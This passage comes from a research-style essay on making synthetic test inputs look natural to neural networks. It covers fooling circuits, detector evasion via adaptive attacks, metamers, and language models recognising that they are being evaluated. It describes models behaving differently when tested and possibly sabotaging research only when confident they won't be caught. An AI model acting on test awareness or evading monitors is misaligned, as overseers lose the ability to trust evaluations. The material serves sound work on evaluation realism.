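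Their other method needs no classifier. Visualisations usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero for natural images and switch on only when activations exceed the range those images produce. All 512 units in one layer then gave nearly the same visualisation, while the network's accuracy did not change.

Both methods also worked on a network trained to resist adversarial examples, though silencing the added units was harder because the activations from photographs and visualisations were closer together. Accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.8%. The old classifier E, which had never seen visualisations from this network, still classified 99.19% of inputs correctly.

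The fooling circuit is a small, hand-built example of what a red team fears, a network that behaves differently on real inputs and recognisably synthetic ones. Ordinary feature visualisations were easy to detect because they are barely optimised to produce the internal features of a photograph. Feature matching should work better against the silent units, since a target mean and variance of zero would keep them inactive. It would also help against unit E, but only if the tester included E's activation in the loss or matched enough other features to change it.

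### Comparing optimised and natural images layer by layer

Few developers would build a fooling circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary Inception-V1. They reasoned that if a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do, in earlier layers as well as the last.

They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualisations for each. At every layer, they measured the similarity between two images' activations using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from lowest to highest. They then placed the result on a scale with two reference points:

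r = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average similarity between visualisations and photographs of the same class, s_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, while 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

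The value was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. The researchers compared a sample of image pairs because the full calculation, over 138 layers and sublayers, would have taken about 1,800 years.

Unfamiliar content alone doesn't explain the gap between visualisations and natural images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with photographs from NINCO, a dataset of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object were much more similar inside the network than a visualisation was to ImageNet photographs of its class. However, visualisations may simply be far more unusual than anything in NINCO.

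The rise in the last layers is not very surprising, since the optimisation maximises a unit in the last layer. The low values in earlier layers don't show that feature matching would fail there, because the standard visualisation method has no loss term for matching those layers. A red team would include one. The result does show that an optimised image can produce the right final answer while most of the network responds to it as it would to an unrelated picture.

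### Which functions a visualisation can explain

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no improvement in finding the most activating image could make the method generally reliable. They treat a unit as a function f from images to numbers between 0 and 1. They assume an ideal visualisation, which gives the user the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. The user must then predict f for another image.

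Someone who always guesses halfway between the minimum and maximum can be wrong by at most half the range. According to the theorem, for several broad classes of function, including neural networks, no way of reading the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. For every function, another in the same class has the same visualisation, and the prediction for that other function is wrong by at least half the range.

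A function of one number x shows why. Suppose its minimum is 0 at x = 0 and its maximum is 1 at x = 1. One such function could stay at 0 until just before x = 1 and then rise steeply. Another could rise steeply just after x = 0 and then stay at 1. Their visualisations are identical, but at x = ½ the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1.

| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict its activation approximately? | Can the user tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
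|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a trained neural network | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It only ever rises or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It is linear in several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out that training usually produces units with informative visualisations, but a user who relies on this needs some other reason to believe it. There is slight evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people interpreted a unit better when the first steps of the optimisation went in nearly the same direction, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score. A broader measure of how straight the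 path was showed no relationship with interpretability.

The theorem has little direct bearing on feature matching, because a red team runs the network on the synthetic input and observes the result, rather than trying to infer a unit's whole behaviour from one image.

### Using the comparison as a check

The layer-by-layer comparison is more useful to a red team. To check an optimised picture of an overturned ambulance, a tester could compare its activations with those of real photographs of overturned vehicles, in layers that the loss did not include. Suppose that in one layer the average similarity is 0.40 between two such photographs and 0.25 between one of them and an unrelated photograph. If the optimised picture's average similarity to the photographs is 0.28, then r = (0.28 − 0.25)/(0.40 − 0.25) = 0.2, so that layer still processes the picture quite differently from the photographs.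 The tester should also run the comparison on the unoptimised rendering to see whether the optimisation helped. A value of r well above 1 would also be suspicious, because the picture might be a near copy of the reference photographs or too close to their average.

Rank correlation compares only the order of activations. Doubling every activation in a layer leaves that order unchanged, so the comparison would miss the unusually strong activations that the silent units depend on. It also gives little weight to any single unit. The largest layer of Inception-V1 has 802,816 activations, so one unit that recognised synthetic images would hardly affect the correlation. A tester should therefore combine the comparison with a trained classifier and scores that measure the size of activations. Geirhos and colleagues describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient. If every cow in the training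 data stands on grass, a realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass even if the unit responded only to grass.

The main defence of feature visualisation predates this critique. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues, who developed the standard method, argued that optimisation separates what causes a unit to activate from what only tends to occur with the cause. They also wrote that visualisation would never give a complete understanding alone, and later work by Olah recommended pairing it with natural examples. Geirhos and colleagues quote these statements and largely agree with the advice. They recommend visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

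Human studies also give defenders some support. In one, people who used visualisations to choose which of two photographs activated a unit more did better than chance, though natural example images helped them more. Fel and colleagues later found that visualisations with natural frequency content helped people more than older ones. So visualisations do contain information, and better methods can increase it. But these studies tested what people learn from a picture. A red team needs the network to process the picture as it would a real scene, and the network may not do so even when the picture is informative to people.

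### Detectors that face optimised inputs

When the loss includes a detector's score, the optimiser searches for an input that the detector will accept as natural. Security researchers have studied this problem for years, mostly with adversarial examples. The attacker in their work, like a red team making a synthetic input, wants the input to pass as natural, but the attacker must also keep the image close to a particular photograph.

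Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of altered images, taken from seven papers. They tried each detector on images optimised without regard to it and on images optimised with full knowledge of it. They also tried some detectors on images optimised against a similar detector. All ten failed when the optimisation took them into account. Five gave no added protection, three forced slightly larger changes to the image, and two helped appreciably only on simple datasets.

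One design attached a small classifier to the activations of an early part of the network. It caught 99% of the images altered by the simple methods in its original evaluation. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the images altered by a stronger method, which was not designed to evade the detector, and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. Images optimised to evade the detector all did so, with changes that were 34% larger on average but still invisible to people.

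The density score did better on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Evading it there took changes nearly twice as large as usual, and people could begin to notice them. The score was useless on CIFAR-10's colour photographs from the start. A statistical test that compared whole sets of images could not distinguish altered from natural CIFAR-10 images either, even with 10,000 of them.

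Another detector seemed to work on MNIST because altered digits used certain rare combinations of pixels more than natural digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of the images, where natural MNIST digits are almost always blank and the alterations had left faint marks. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. A tester who finds a difference between synthetic and natural inputs should check for a similar cause, because the network under test may ignore the edges.

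The most resistant detector randomly switched units off and flagged images for which the network's answers varied. It caught 95% of altered CIFAR-10 images when the optimisation was not designed to evade it. It still caught 60% of images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, but a later, better attempt succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times as large as usual, though people still couldn't see them.

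By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an evaluation against inputs designed to defeat them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, including some detectors, and at least partly defeated them all. They attributed most of the original successes to weak tests. One detector flagged images if adding random noise changed the network's scores too much. Its developers had reported that it caught 71.4% of altered images, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0%, below its false-alarm rate on natural images. Any check based on stability under small changes, including the 2025 one above, may be defeated in the same way if the tester also puts that check in the loss.

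Their result on another system is the most encouraging in this literature for feature matching. The system classified CIFAR-10 images using features from an existing network, and a detector rejected images with unusual class probabilities. The researchers adjusted each image until its features matched those of a real image from another class, and every adjusted image was misclassified and got past the detector. Once the features matched, everything the system computed from them matched too, as the data processing inequality implies.

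The same result shows the danger of choosing the wrong target. The target features came from a different class, so the system treated the altered image as an ordinary example of that class. If a red team matched its ambulance picture to one photograph of an empty street, the picture might evade every later detector because the network no longer recognised an ambulance.

One of the thirteen defences failed only partly. It used a separate detector for each class, trained on inputs optimised to fool it. Its robust accuracy, the share of inputs handled correctly despite such optimisation, fell from a reported 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, both at a 5% false-positive rate. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that further effort would lower these figures much. Training a detector on the inputs it will face seems to help, but the defence was still far from reliable.

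### The transport-based detector

Karkar and colleagues reported a much better result for a detector based on how activations move through a network. In a residual network, each block m adds an adjustment rₘ to the activations it receives:

xₘ₊₁ = xₘ + rₘ(xₘ)

The researchers treat each image as a point that moves a short distance at every block. An altered image starts close to its original but ends in the region of another class, so at some block it must move differently from the original. Their detector records two numbers per block, the average squared size of the movement and the cosine of its angle to a fixed direction. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, uses these numbers to classify the image as natural or not.

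On CIFAR-10, this detector was more accurate than one based on covariance-scaled distance for every kind of alteration, usually by 8 to 16 percentage points. The researchers also trained some networks to minimise the total movement, which made natural images move more alike and raised the covariance-scaled detector's accuracy by 8.3 points on average.

They then optimised images to evade the detectors in two tests. In the first, the optimiser had access only to whether the detector flagged an image. On an ordinary network, 16.5% of the altered images that the transport detector had flagged then evaded it, compared with 25.7% for the covariance-scaled detector. On the network with reduced movement, these figures fell to 6.8% and 12.9%. In the second test, the optimiser also used the detector's features, and 14% of the flagged images evaded the transport detector on the network with reduced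 movement.

Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection falls from nearly 100% to 85% at worst, but the 85% applies to the specially trained network. On the ordinary network, the 16.5% from the simpler test already implies a detection rate of about 82%.

### Why the results differ

The detector that fell to 0% and the one that stayed at 85% were not tested equally hard, so these figures are not a fair comparison of their quality. Karkar and colleagues limited the part of the search directed at the detector to 50 rounds. Their random forest also has no gradients, so the optimiser had to use an indirect measure of the detector's output. They say that a stronger test was probably possible.

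A lack of usable gradients can make a system look secure when it isn't. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied was a network designed to have erratic gradients, rather than a detector. Its developers had reported 50% accuracy under attack for their best version. A search that averaged out the erratic behaviour reduced this to 0.16%.

A detector that combines measurements from every block gives an optimiser more conditions to satisfy than one that uses only the last layer. For one 50-layer network, the transport detector used 32 numbers and the covariance-scaled detector used 5. Even 32 conditions are few compared with the thousands of values in a small image, so the extra conditions may slow an optimiser down without stopping it.

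*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports a harder test of a detector that also looks for inconsistencies between layers, using the same kind of network and dataset, ResNet-110 and CIFAR-10. The researchers optimised each image against the classifier and the detector together, with three balances between the two aims. At a 5% false-positive rate, robust accuracy was between 20.7% and 23.4% when the detector worked alone. The detectors and measures differ, so the transport detector might not fall as far, but the result suggests that its 85% reflects limited effort in testing more than a property of layer-based detection.

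The other major difference is how much the image may change, and a red team has more freedom here than any of these researchers. Tramèr and colleagues mostly allowed each pixel value to change by about 3% of its range, because larger changes might be visible. A red team following Christiano's standard can make visible changes as long as the situation stays the same. But an adversarial example starts as a real photograph, so most of its features are already natural, while a rendering's features are less natural at the start.

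Recent work has made the comparisons fairer. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that detectors which look reliable in ordinary tests often fail against inputs optimised to evade them, and it includes such inputs in its final evaluation. The best-designed recent comparison is in *Learning to Verify* (November 2026). It sets all detectors to a 5% false-positive rate and, on three image datasets, tests each one against inputs optimised for that detector's own score. These inputs evaded the new detector substantially less often than they evaded the older ones. The paper also tests a version without the "signatures" that give its training method its name, and this simpler version separated optimised from natural inputs better overall. The comparison revealed this only because it tested each version against inputs optimised for that version.

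### Checking with a held-out detector

These studies suggest that a red team can usually get a synthetic input past any one detector. A good score on that detector is therefore very weak evidence that the input looks natural to the network. The tester needs at least one detector that the optimisation did not use.

A held-out detector should use different layers and a different kind of score from the detector used in the optimisation, because a second copy of the same detector may miss the same images. If the loss used means and variances from the early layers, for example, the held-out detector could use a classifier trained on activations from later layers, together with a largest-deviation score. Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors of the same design on separate halves of the data and optimised images against one of them. On MNIST, 84% of these images also evaded the other, and slightly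 larger changes raised this to 98%. Researchers use similar classifiers on language models' activations to probe for evaluation awareness.

The tester also has to confirm that the held-out detector works. It should flag most of the original renderings; otherwise, its failure to flag the optimised versions is not evidence that they look natural. The tester also needs to know how often it flags real photographs of unusual scenes, to separate the effect of rare content from that of synthetic origin. If the detector flags 5% of such photographs, it should flag about five of a hundred independent synthetic pictures that are equivalent to them. If it flags none, the pictures might well be too typical, since equivalent pictures would produce that result only about 0.6% of the time.

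If a tester chooses among pictures by their held-out score, the check gradually becomes part of the optimisation. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unnatural pictures, and the tester makes 50 of them and keeps any that pass. If the detector's errors are independent, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will pass. The tester should decide in advance how many pictures to check and report how many failed. As with set-aside layers, each revision of the method needs a new check. Here, that means a detector trained on the latest synthetic pictures and on photographs that the optimisation never used.

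## Experiments with different inputs that a network treats as the same

Feature matching usually constrains only summary statistics, so a detector can still find many differences. Metamers are a stricter test. To make one, researchers optimise an image until nearly all its activations at a chosen layer match those of a single photograph. They then test how people or other networks classify the new image.

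The term "metamer" comes from colour vision. A mixture of red and green light can look the same yellow as light of a single wavelength, because both excite each of the eye's three types of colour sensor by the same amount.

### Matching one photograph instead of a dataset

A metamer is optimised to match every activation at every position for one real image, whereas reference statistics from a dataset specify only a few thousand averages. Because the target activations come from a real image, they are certainly natural, and the researchers know what the image depicts.

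Matching activations constrains the image more at some layers than at others. The first layer of ResNet-50 outputs 802,816 activations, over five times the 150,528 values in the input image, so an image that matches them all is nearly identical to the original photograph. The pooling layer near the end outputs 2,048, so matching them constrains the pixels only slightly more than matching summary statistics does.

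A red team could rarely use the method directly, since a tester who already has a real photograph of the overturned ambulance doesn't need a synthetic one. Metamers are useful here as a controlled experiment on how much two inputs can still differ even when their features at one layer match almost perfectly.

### What people recognise

In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison with people, using metamers for image and speech networks. People recognised metamers from early layers but not from deep layers.

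The fullest study is by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started each metamer from random noise, so that nothing in the starting image favoured a particular object, and reduced

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A lists the photograph's activations at the chosen layer and A′ lists the metamer's. Each run took 24,000 steps, and the maximum step size halved every 3,000.

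Many units output zero whenever their total input is negative, and their gradient is then zero too. Random noise leaves many units in this state, where gradient descent can't move them. The researchers therefore had to change the usual calculation at the matched layer, computing the gradient as if these units were still responding.

Gradient descent never produces an exact match, so each metamer had to pass two checks. First, its activations had to agree with the photograph's better than those of random pairs of training images, judged against a million such pairs. The researchers required this for two kinds of correlation and for the signal-to-noise ratio, which for activations x and y is

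10 log₁₀( Σx² / Σ(x − y)² )

in decibels. A remaining distance of 0.1 in the first formula corresponds to 20 decibels. Second, the network had to give the metamer and the photograph the same label.

The matches only had to be better than random pairs, which is easy, but they were much better, often with correlations close to 1. Even so, a summary of the whole layer can hide a large error in one unit. Suppose a layer has 100,000 activations with an average square of 1, and one of them is wrong by 10. The signal-to-noise ratio is still 30 decibels. A red team worried about a single unit that responds when the model is being tested would have to check that unit separately.

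For the image task, the researchers took 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as "elephant" and "truck". Participants saw a photograph or metamer for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people were right about 89% of the time on natural photographs.

The study covered five standard image networks and five trained on larger datasets. For all ten, people's accuracy fell as the matched layer got deeper and was near chance at the last layers. The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so the metamers did not consistently look like some other object.

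The speech results were similar. Participants heard a two-second clip and named the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. In the laboratory version, they identified about 86% of the words in natural clips. Metamers from the late layers of both speech networks sounded like noise, and participants recognised far fewer words in them.

The quality of the match varied somewhat between metamers but did not predict which ones people could recognise, so failed optimisation doesn't explain these results. Choosing from 16 icons also makes the metamers seem more recognisable than they are, because a hint of shape or colour can be enough to beat chance.

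### Training changes that help

Feather and colleagues also tested whether other kinds of training, or small changes in design, would produce metamers that people could recognise.

| Change to the network | Effect on people's recognition of its metamers |
|---|---|
| Learning without labels | Some improvement at middle layers, but still close to chance at the end |
| Training on pictures with altered textures, to encourage the use of shape | No detectable improvement |
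| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, including at late layers |
| Training with random changes as large as the adversarial ones | No comparable improvement |
| Filters that reduce aliasing | Large improvement at middle layers, little at the end |

The main comparison included five adversarially trained image networks, which had learned to label adversarial examples correctly. All five produced more recognisable metamers than ordinary networks did, but people still recognised their late-layer metamers less well than natural photographs. For the speech networks, applying the adversarial changes to a simulation of the inner ear's output worked better than applying them to the raw sound.

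Resistance to adversarial examples doesn't fully explain the improvement. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognition was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much better. That version smoothed its activations before discarding positions, which prevents aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a system samples fine detail too coarsely. The other version had a first stage modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. A red team therefore can't use a robustness score to predict whether people will recognise its matched pictures.

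Adding a smoothness penalty is an easier way to make the pictures look better, because it doesn't change the network. With the standard AlexNet, the penalty made metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did. It also made their features match those of the natural images less closely. At one early layer, only 2 of 400 metamers passed the checks under the strongest penalty.

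### Whether other networks recognise them

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the other networks for the same kind of task, to test whether the metamers looked like noise only to people. If so, the cause might be some general difference between brains and artificial networks. Other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, but did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks.

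Other networks' accuracy also closely tracked people's on the same images, across 219 layers of the image networks. The researchers conclude that much of what a standard network ignores is peculiar to that network and not something the task requires it to ignore. On this account, adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

This explanation suggests optimising one image against several networks, since they are unlikely to share the same peculiarities. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, taking ten optimisation steps towards a match in one network, then ten in the next, for 4,000 rounds. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth, then tested the images on about 25 other networks.

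Late-layer metamers made with a single network were still unrecognisable. Those made with a group of four ordinary convolutional networks, or with a group of three adversarially trained ones, were much more recognisable. The researchers report that other networks gave the intended label to 42% of late-layer metamers on average, compared with less than 20% in most of their earlier experiments. Accuracy varied widely between these other networks. It was only 48% for early layers, which is surprising because matching an early layer should almost reproduce the photograph. Noise left in the images may have lowered accuracy.

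Vision transformers gave different results. A group of ordinary transformers produced images that didn't look natural and that other networks couldn't recognise. Adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked remarkably natural, but other networks recognised them poorly. Natural appearance and recognition by other networks therefore don't imply each other.

Lukas and colleagues used automatic image measures and their own inspection, not an experiment with human participants, so their statements about what people would recognise are tentative. Taking turns between networks also has a drawback for a red team, because a step that improves the match in another network can worsen it in the one being tested. The tester would need to measure the final match in the tested network, and perhaps finish with some steps on that network alone.

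### Images that pass at the edge of vision

People see much less detail away from the point they are looking at. A common theory is that the brain represents the edge of the visual field partly through local texture statistics. If so, an image that matches the original on similar statistics might pass for it there, even though it looks wrong when viewed directly.

Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, tested this with two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. For each network, they made images that matched photographs at the second-to-last layer. They also made "texforms", images from an existing texture model of peripheral vision. Twelve people tried to tell both kinds of image from the originals at different distances from the centre of gaze.

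In one task, participants saw three images in succession for a tenth of a second each and picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw an image at the centre and chose which of two images at the sides matched it. They almost always distinguished the ordinary network's images from the originals, wherever the images appeared. With the adversarially trained network's images, accuracy fell as the images appeared further from the centre, and reached chance slightly beyond 30 degrees, or roughly three fist-widths at arm's length. Accuracy fell similarly for the texforms.

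The researchers had set the texforms' overall distortion to resemble that of the adversarially trained network's images, so the results were bound to be somewhat similar. But they used the same images at every viewing position, which makes the parallel decline more informative. It suggests that adversarial training makes a network discard some of the same detail as peripheral vision, though a study of twelve participants can't establish that the two work in the same way.

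Harrington and Deza also examined how each network grouped the images in its last layer. The ordinary network could separate its own matched images by class almost perfectly, while the adversarially trained network could not. The two networks had the same design and training photographs, so a different training method was enough to turn a clear example of a class into something close to noise.

### Searching from the human side

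Feather and colleagues looked for changes that don't affect a network's response and tested whether people notice them. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, by contrast, changed a photograph along directions that do affect the response of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and measured how far they could go before people noticed.

They first computed Gram matrices for 1,000 photographs, recording which channels were active together. From these they extracted directions that varied independently across photographs and kept the three most important at each of three layers. Eight participants then saw the original and an altered version, followed by a repeat of one of them, and said which one was repeated. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and an error made it larger. New images appeared within seconds, so the search could adjust to each person's answers through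 all 54 combinations of layer, direction and viewing position.

People were much less sensitive to changes in the first layer's statistics than to changes in later ones. With the images 4 degrees from the centre of gaze, the average threshold was about 51 standard deviations for the first layer, 0.5 for a later layer and 0.17 for the final pooling layer, where the standard deviations are measured over natural photographs. A picture could therefore look the same as the original to a person even though one of its first-layer statistics was far outside the natural range.

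The size of the ratio is unreliable because the directions at different layers account for different shares of the natural variation. Kamao and colleagues therefore compared the threshold images directly, using contrast and three measures of image similarity, and again found the lowest sensitivity for the first layer. Participants saw each image for only a fifth of a second and never looked straight at it, so someone inspecting the images carefully would probably notice smaller changes.

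This is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that disagreement is greatest at late layers, because the experiments measure different kinds of disagreement. Many changes that are obvious to people don't affect late layers, while the first layer registers changes that people miss. By Christiano's standard, the late-layer disagreement is less worrying, since a difference that the network doesn't register can't affect its behaviour. But a difference that only the network registers could invalidate a test without any reviewer noticing.

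### Metamers of graph networks

The same method works on inputs other than pictures and sounds. A graph neural network processes a set of connected items, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and updates each item's description using its neighbours' descriptions. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the links fixed and optimised the items' descriptions until the activations at a chosen layer matched those from the original graph.

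On the citation dataset Cora, matching only the first layer of one standard network produced new descriptions with 11% similarity to the originals, yet the network gave 96% of the papers the same label. The other five network designs gave broadly similar results on this dataset.

They explain this by counting the directions in which an item's description can change. If the description has d values and small changes to them can alter the layer's output in r independent ways, then d − r directions leave the output unchanged. With 1,000 values and a layer of 64 units, there are at least 936 such directions. Widening the hidden layer from 16 to 64 units reduced the problem. Adversarial training also helped, and was the most consistent of the three other changes they tried.

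Changing the links instead of the descriptions gave a different result. In two networks, the optimised links stayed almost identical to the originals by the researchers' measure, but only about 80% of the labels stayed the same. The researchers conclude that these networks have no metamers of this kind. But a failed search is weak evidence of that, particularly because links are either present or absent and gradient descent has to approximate them with intermediate values.

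Xu and colleagues had no human judges, and a person couldn't recognise a paper at a glance from a list of numbers describing it. They did retrain each network on the altered descriptions made for the other networks and test it on the original data. Accuracy fell by less than five percentage points, although they describe some of the losses as dramatic. The altered descriptions evidently still contained much of what other networks needed to learn the task, so a low similarity score doesn't mean an input has lost its content.

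### A defect, or a fact the tester can ignore

The image experiments confirm that a synthetic image can closely match a natural image's features without depicting anything. A late-layer metamer of an elephant photograph puts the network into nearly the same state as the photograph does, but it looks like noise to people.

One interpretation is that the network's features are defective. A good representation of an elephant should require an input that looks like an elephant, and other training methods come closer to this, so the fault isn't inevitable. Josh McDermott, the senior researcher on the 2023 study, told MIT News that such unnatural signals are "very diagnostic of the representations in the model". But the defect may have little effect in ordinary use. Networks and people often make similar judgements about natural images and sounds even when they disagree about signals derived from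 the network, and a photo classifier is unlikely to be given this noise by accident.

The other reading is that the tester can ignore how the picture looks, because a close enough match produces the same output as the photograph. This is mostly right for a metamer of a known photograph, but the match must be close in every unit that affects the behaviour.

It also depends on nothing else reading the earlier layers, because a metamer's activations usually differ from the photograph's before the matched layer. Feather and colleagues avoided this problem in networks with skip connections by matching only at points where all the branches had merged. A red team would have to do the same and also consider any separate monitor that reads earlier activations.

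When developers train a network to give the right answer on a metamer it failed, the network may learn to treat that noise differently without changing how it treats the real photograph. Layers after the matched one receive almost the same correction as they would from the photograph, because that correction depends only on activations from the matched layer onwards. Earlier layers, however, receive a correction suited to noise. Since what a network ignores depends heavily on its training, the red team should make new pictures after each round instead of reusing the old ones.

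The argument for ignoring how an input looks is much weaker when the target is a set of dataset statistics. A metamer takes its correct label from the photograph it was made to match, but a noise-like picture that matches only the statistics of winter streets has no such label. In that case, the red team needs the picture to still show an overturned ambulance, even though Christiano's standard doesn't require the picture to fool a person.

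Keeping the scene recognisable may be easier than the metamer experiments suggest, because they deliberately started from noise. A tester who starts from a rendering and stops as soon as the match is good enough will probably keep more of the scene. The tester can then use other networks for a quick first check on whether the ambulance is still recognisable, since their accuracy predicts people's fairly well. The natural-looking images from adversarially trained transformers would often fail this check, so a person should look at the rejected images before the tester discards them.

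## Attempts to make tests of language models look real

Current language models often recognise a test, and some behave differently when they do, so the worry that a model might behave well only during tests has become a practical one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the sessions from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

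*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. The first two can move in opposite directions. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after each session, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But unprompted, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures because a falling rate of spontaneous mentions could mean either that a model notices fewer tests or that it has stopped saying so.

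The evidence on whether models act on this awareness is mixed. According to the same paper, experiments that changed a model's internal representation of being tested also changed its safety-related behaviour, though the direction varied between models. In another study, adding or removing statements about being tested in a model's written reasoning had little or no effect. But even the possibility that models act on this awareness makes test results hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

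### What carries over from images

The same general plan applies to language models, with real conversations in place of photographs, but words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has a fixed embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Gradient descent could move an embedding to a point between "ambulance" and "truck", but no word corresponds to that point.

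The gradient can still suggest replacements. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding e, then switching to a token with embedding e′ changes the loss by roughly

g · (e′ − e)

Suppose e = (1, 0) and g = (2, −1). For a candidate at (0.5, 0.2), the predicted change in loss is 2 × (−0.5) − 1 × 0.2 = −1.2. For one at (1.5, 0.5), it is +0.5, so the tester would try the first candidate. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes to the embedding, and replacing a token is a large one. The tester therefore has to run the model on the most promising candidates and keep those that actually lower the loss. The search can easily produce nonsense, so it also needs a way to keep the text readable.

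"Natural" has a different meaning here too. The whole session has to resemble real use, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the files and the output of any tools. The wording of a question doesn't settle this, because exam questions are ordinary English and real users sometimes type them. A model that works through many steps can also detect inconsistencies between them, as agents can in the theory of illusory attacks.

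### Awareness caused by the environment or by the task

Many recent tests use Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. One language model, the auditor, plays the user and invents any tool results, while the model being tested, the target, responds. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic reworked scenarios by hand to reduce how often models' outputs mentioned being tested. This removes some obvious flaws, but it selects for scenarios in which models don't mention a test, and a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

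*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a model might realise it is being tested. The environment might look fake, for example because a tool returns implausible output, or the task itself might be suspicious, because people rarely give a model such an opportunity to do harm.

They collected real sessions in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then summarised the tasks and had an auditor recreate them in a simulated version of Claude Code. Since the tasks were the same, any remaining difference between the real and simulated sessions had to come mainly from the environment. They used the same simulation for scenarios in which a model could sabotage AI safety research.

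When models compared a real session with a simulated one on an ordinary task, the best model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, often citing the high stakes. The researchers found no sabotage by the four models they tested, but acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

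As with the overturned ambulance, the unusual content that the test needs may reveal that it is a test. Souly and colleagues argue that the model's behaviour in the test can still represent its behaviour in a real high-stakes task, if that task would make the model equally suspicious. This seems right unless something else in the real situation would reassure the model, such as months of consistent records that a simulation lacks.

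*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) also suggests that better details help only up to a point. The researchers gave auditors real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They then measured the realism win rate, or how often a model judges a test transcript more realistic than a real one. A rate of 50% would mean the model cannot tell them apart. For tests of whether models cheat on coding tasks, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of cheating did not change significantly.

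*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a prompt generator that made individual messages harder to distinguish from real ones but did not make whole audits more realistic. The judge's explanations mentioned the structure of the story and the harmful scenario itself as reasons the audits seemed unrealistic.

### Spending more computation on realism

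Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, use copies of the target, the model under test, to make the test look more real. Before each step, the auditor drafts four possible actions. In each of two rounds, a copy of the target criticises each draft and the auditor revises it. Another copy then compares versions in pairs and picks the one that looks most like real use. This is trial and error in Christiano's sense.

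They tried the method on 149 scenarios, using real chat transcripts for comparison.

| Model under test | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With critique and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

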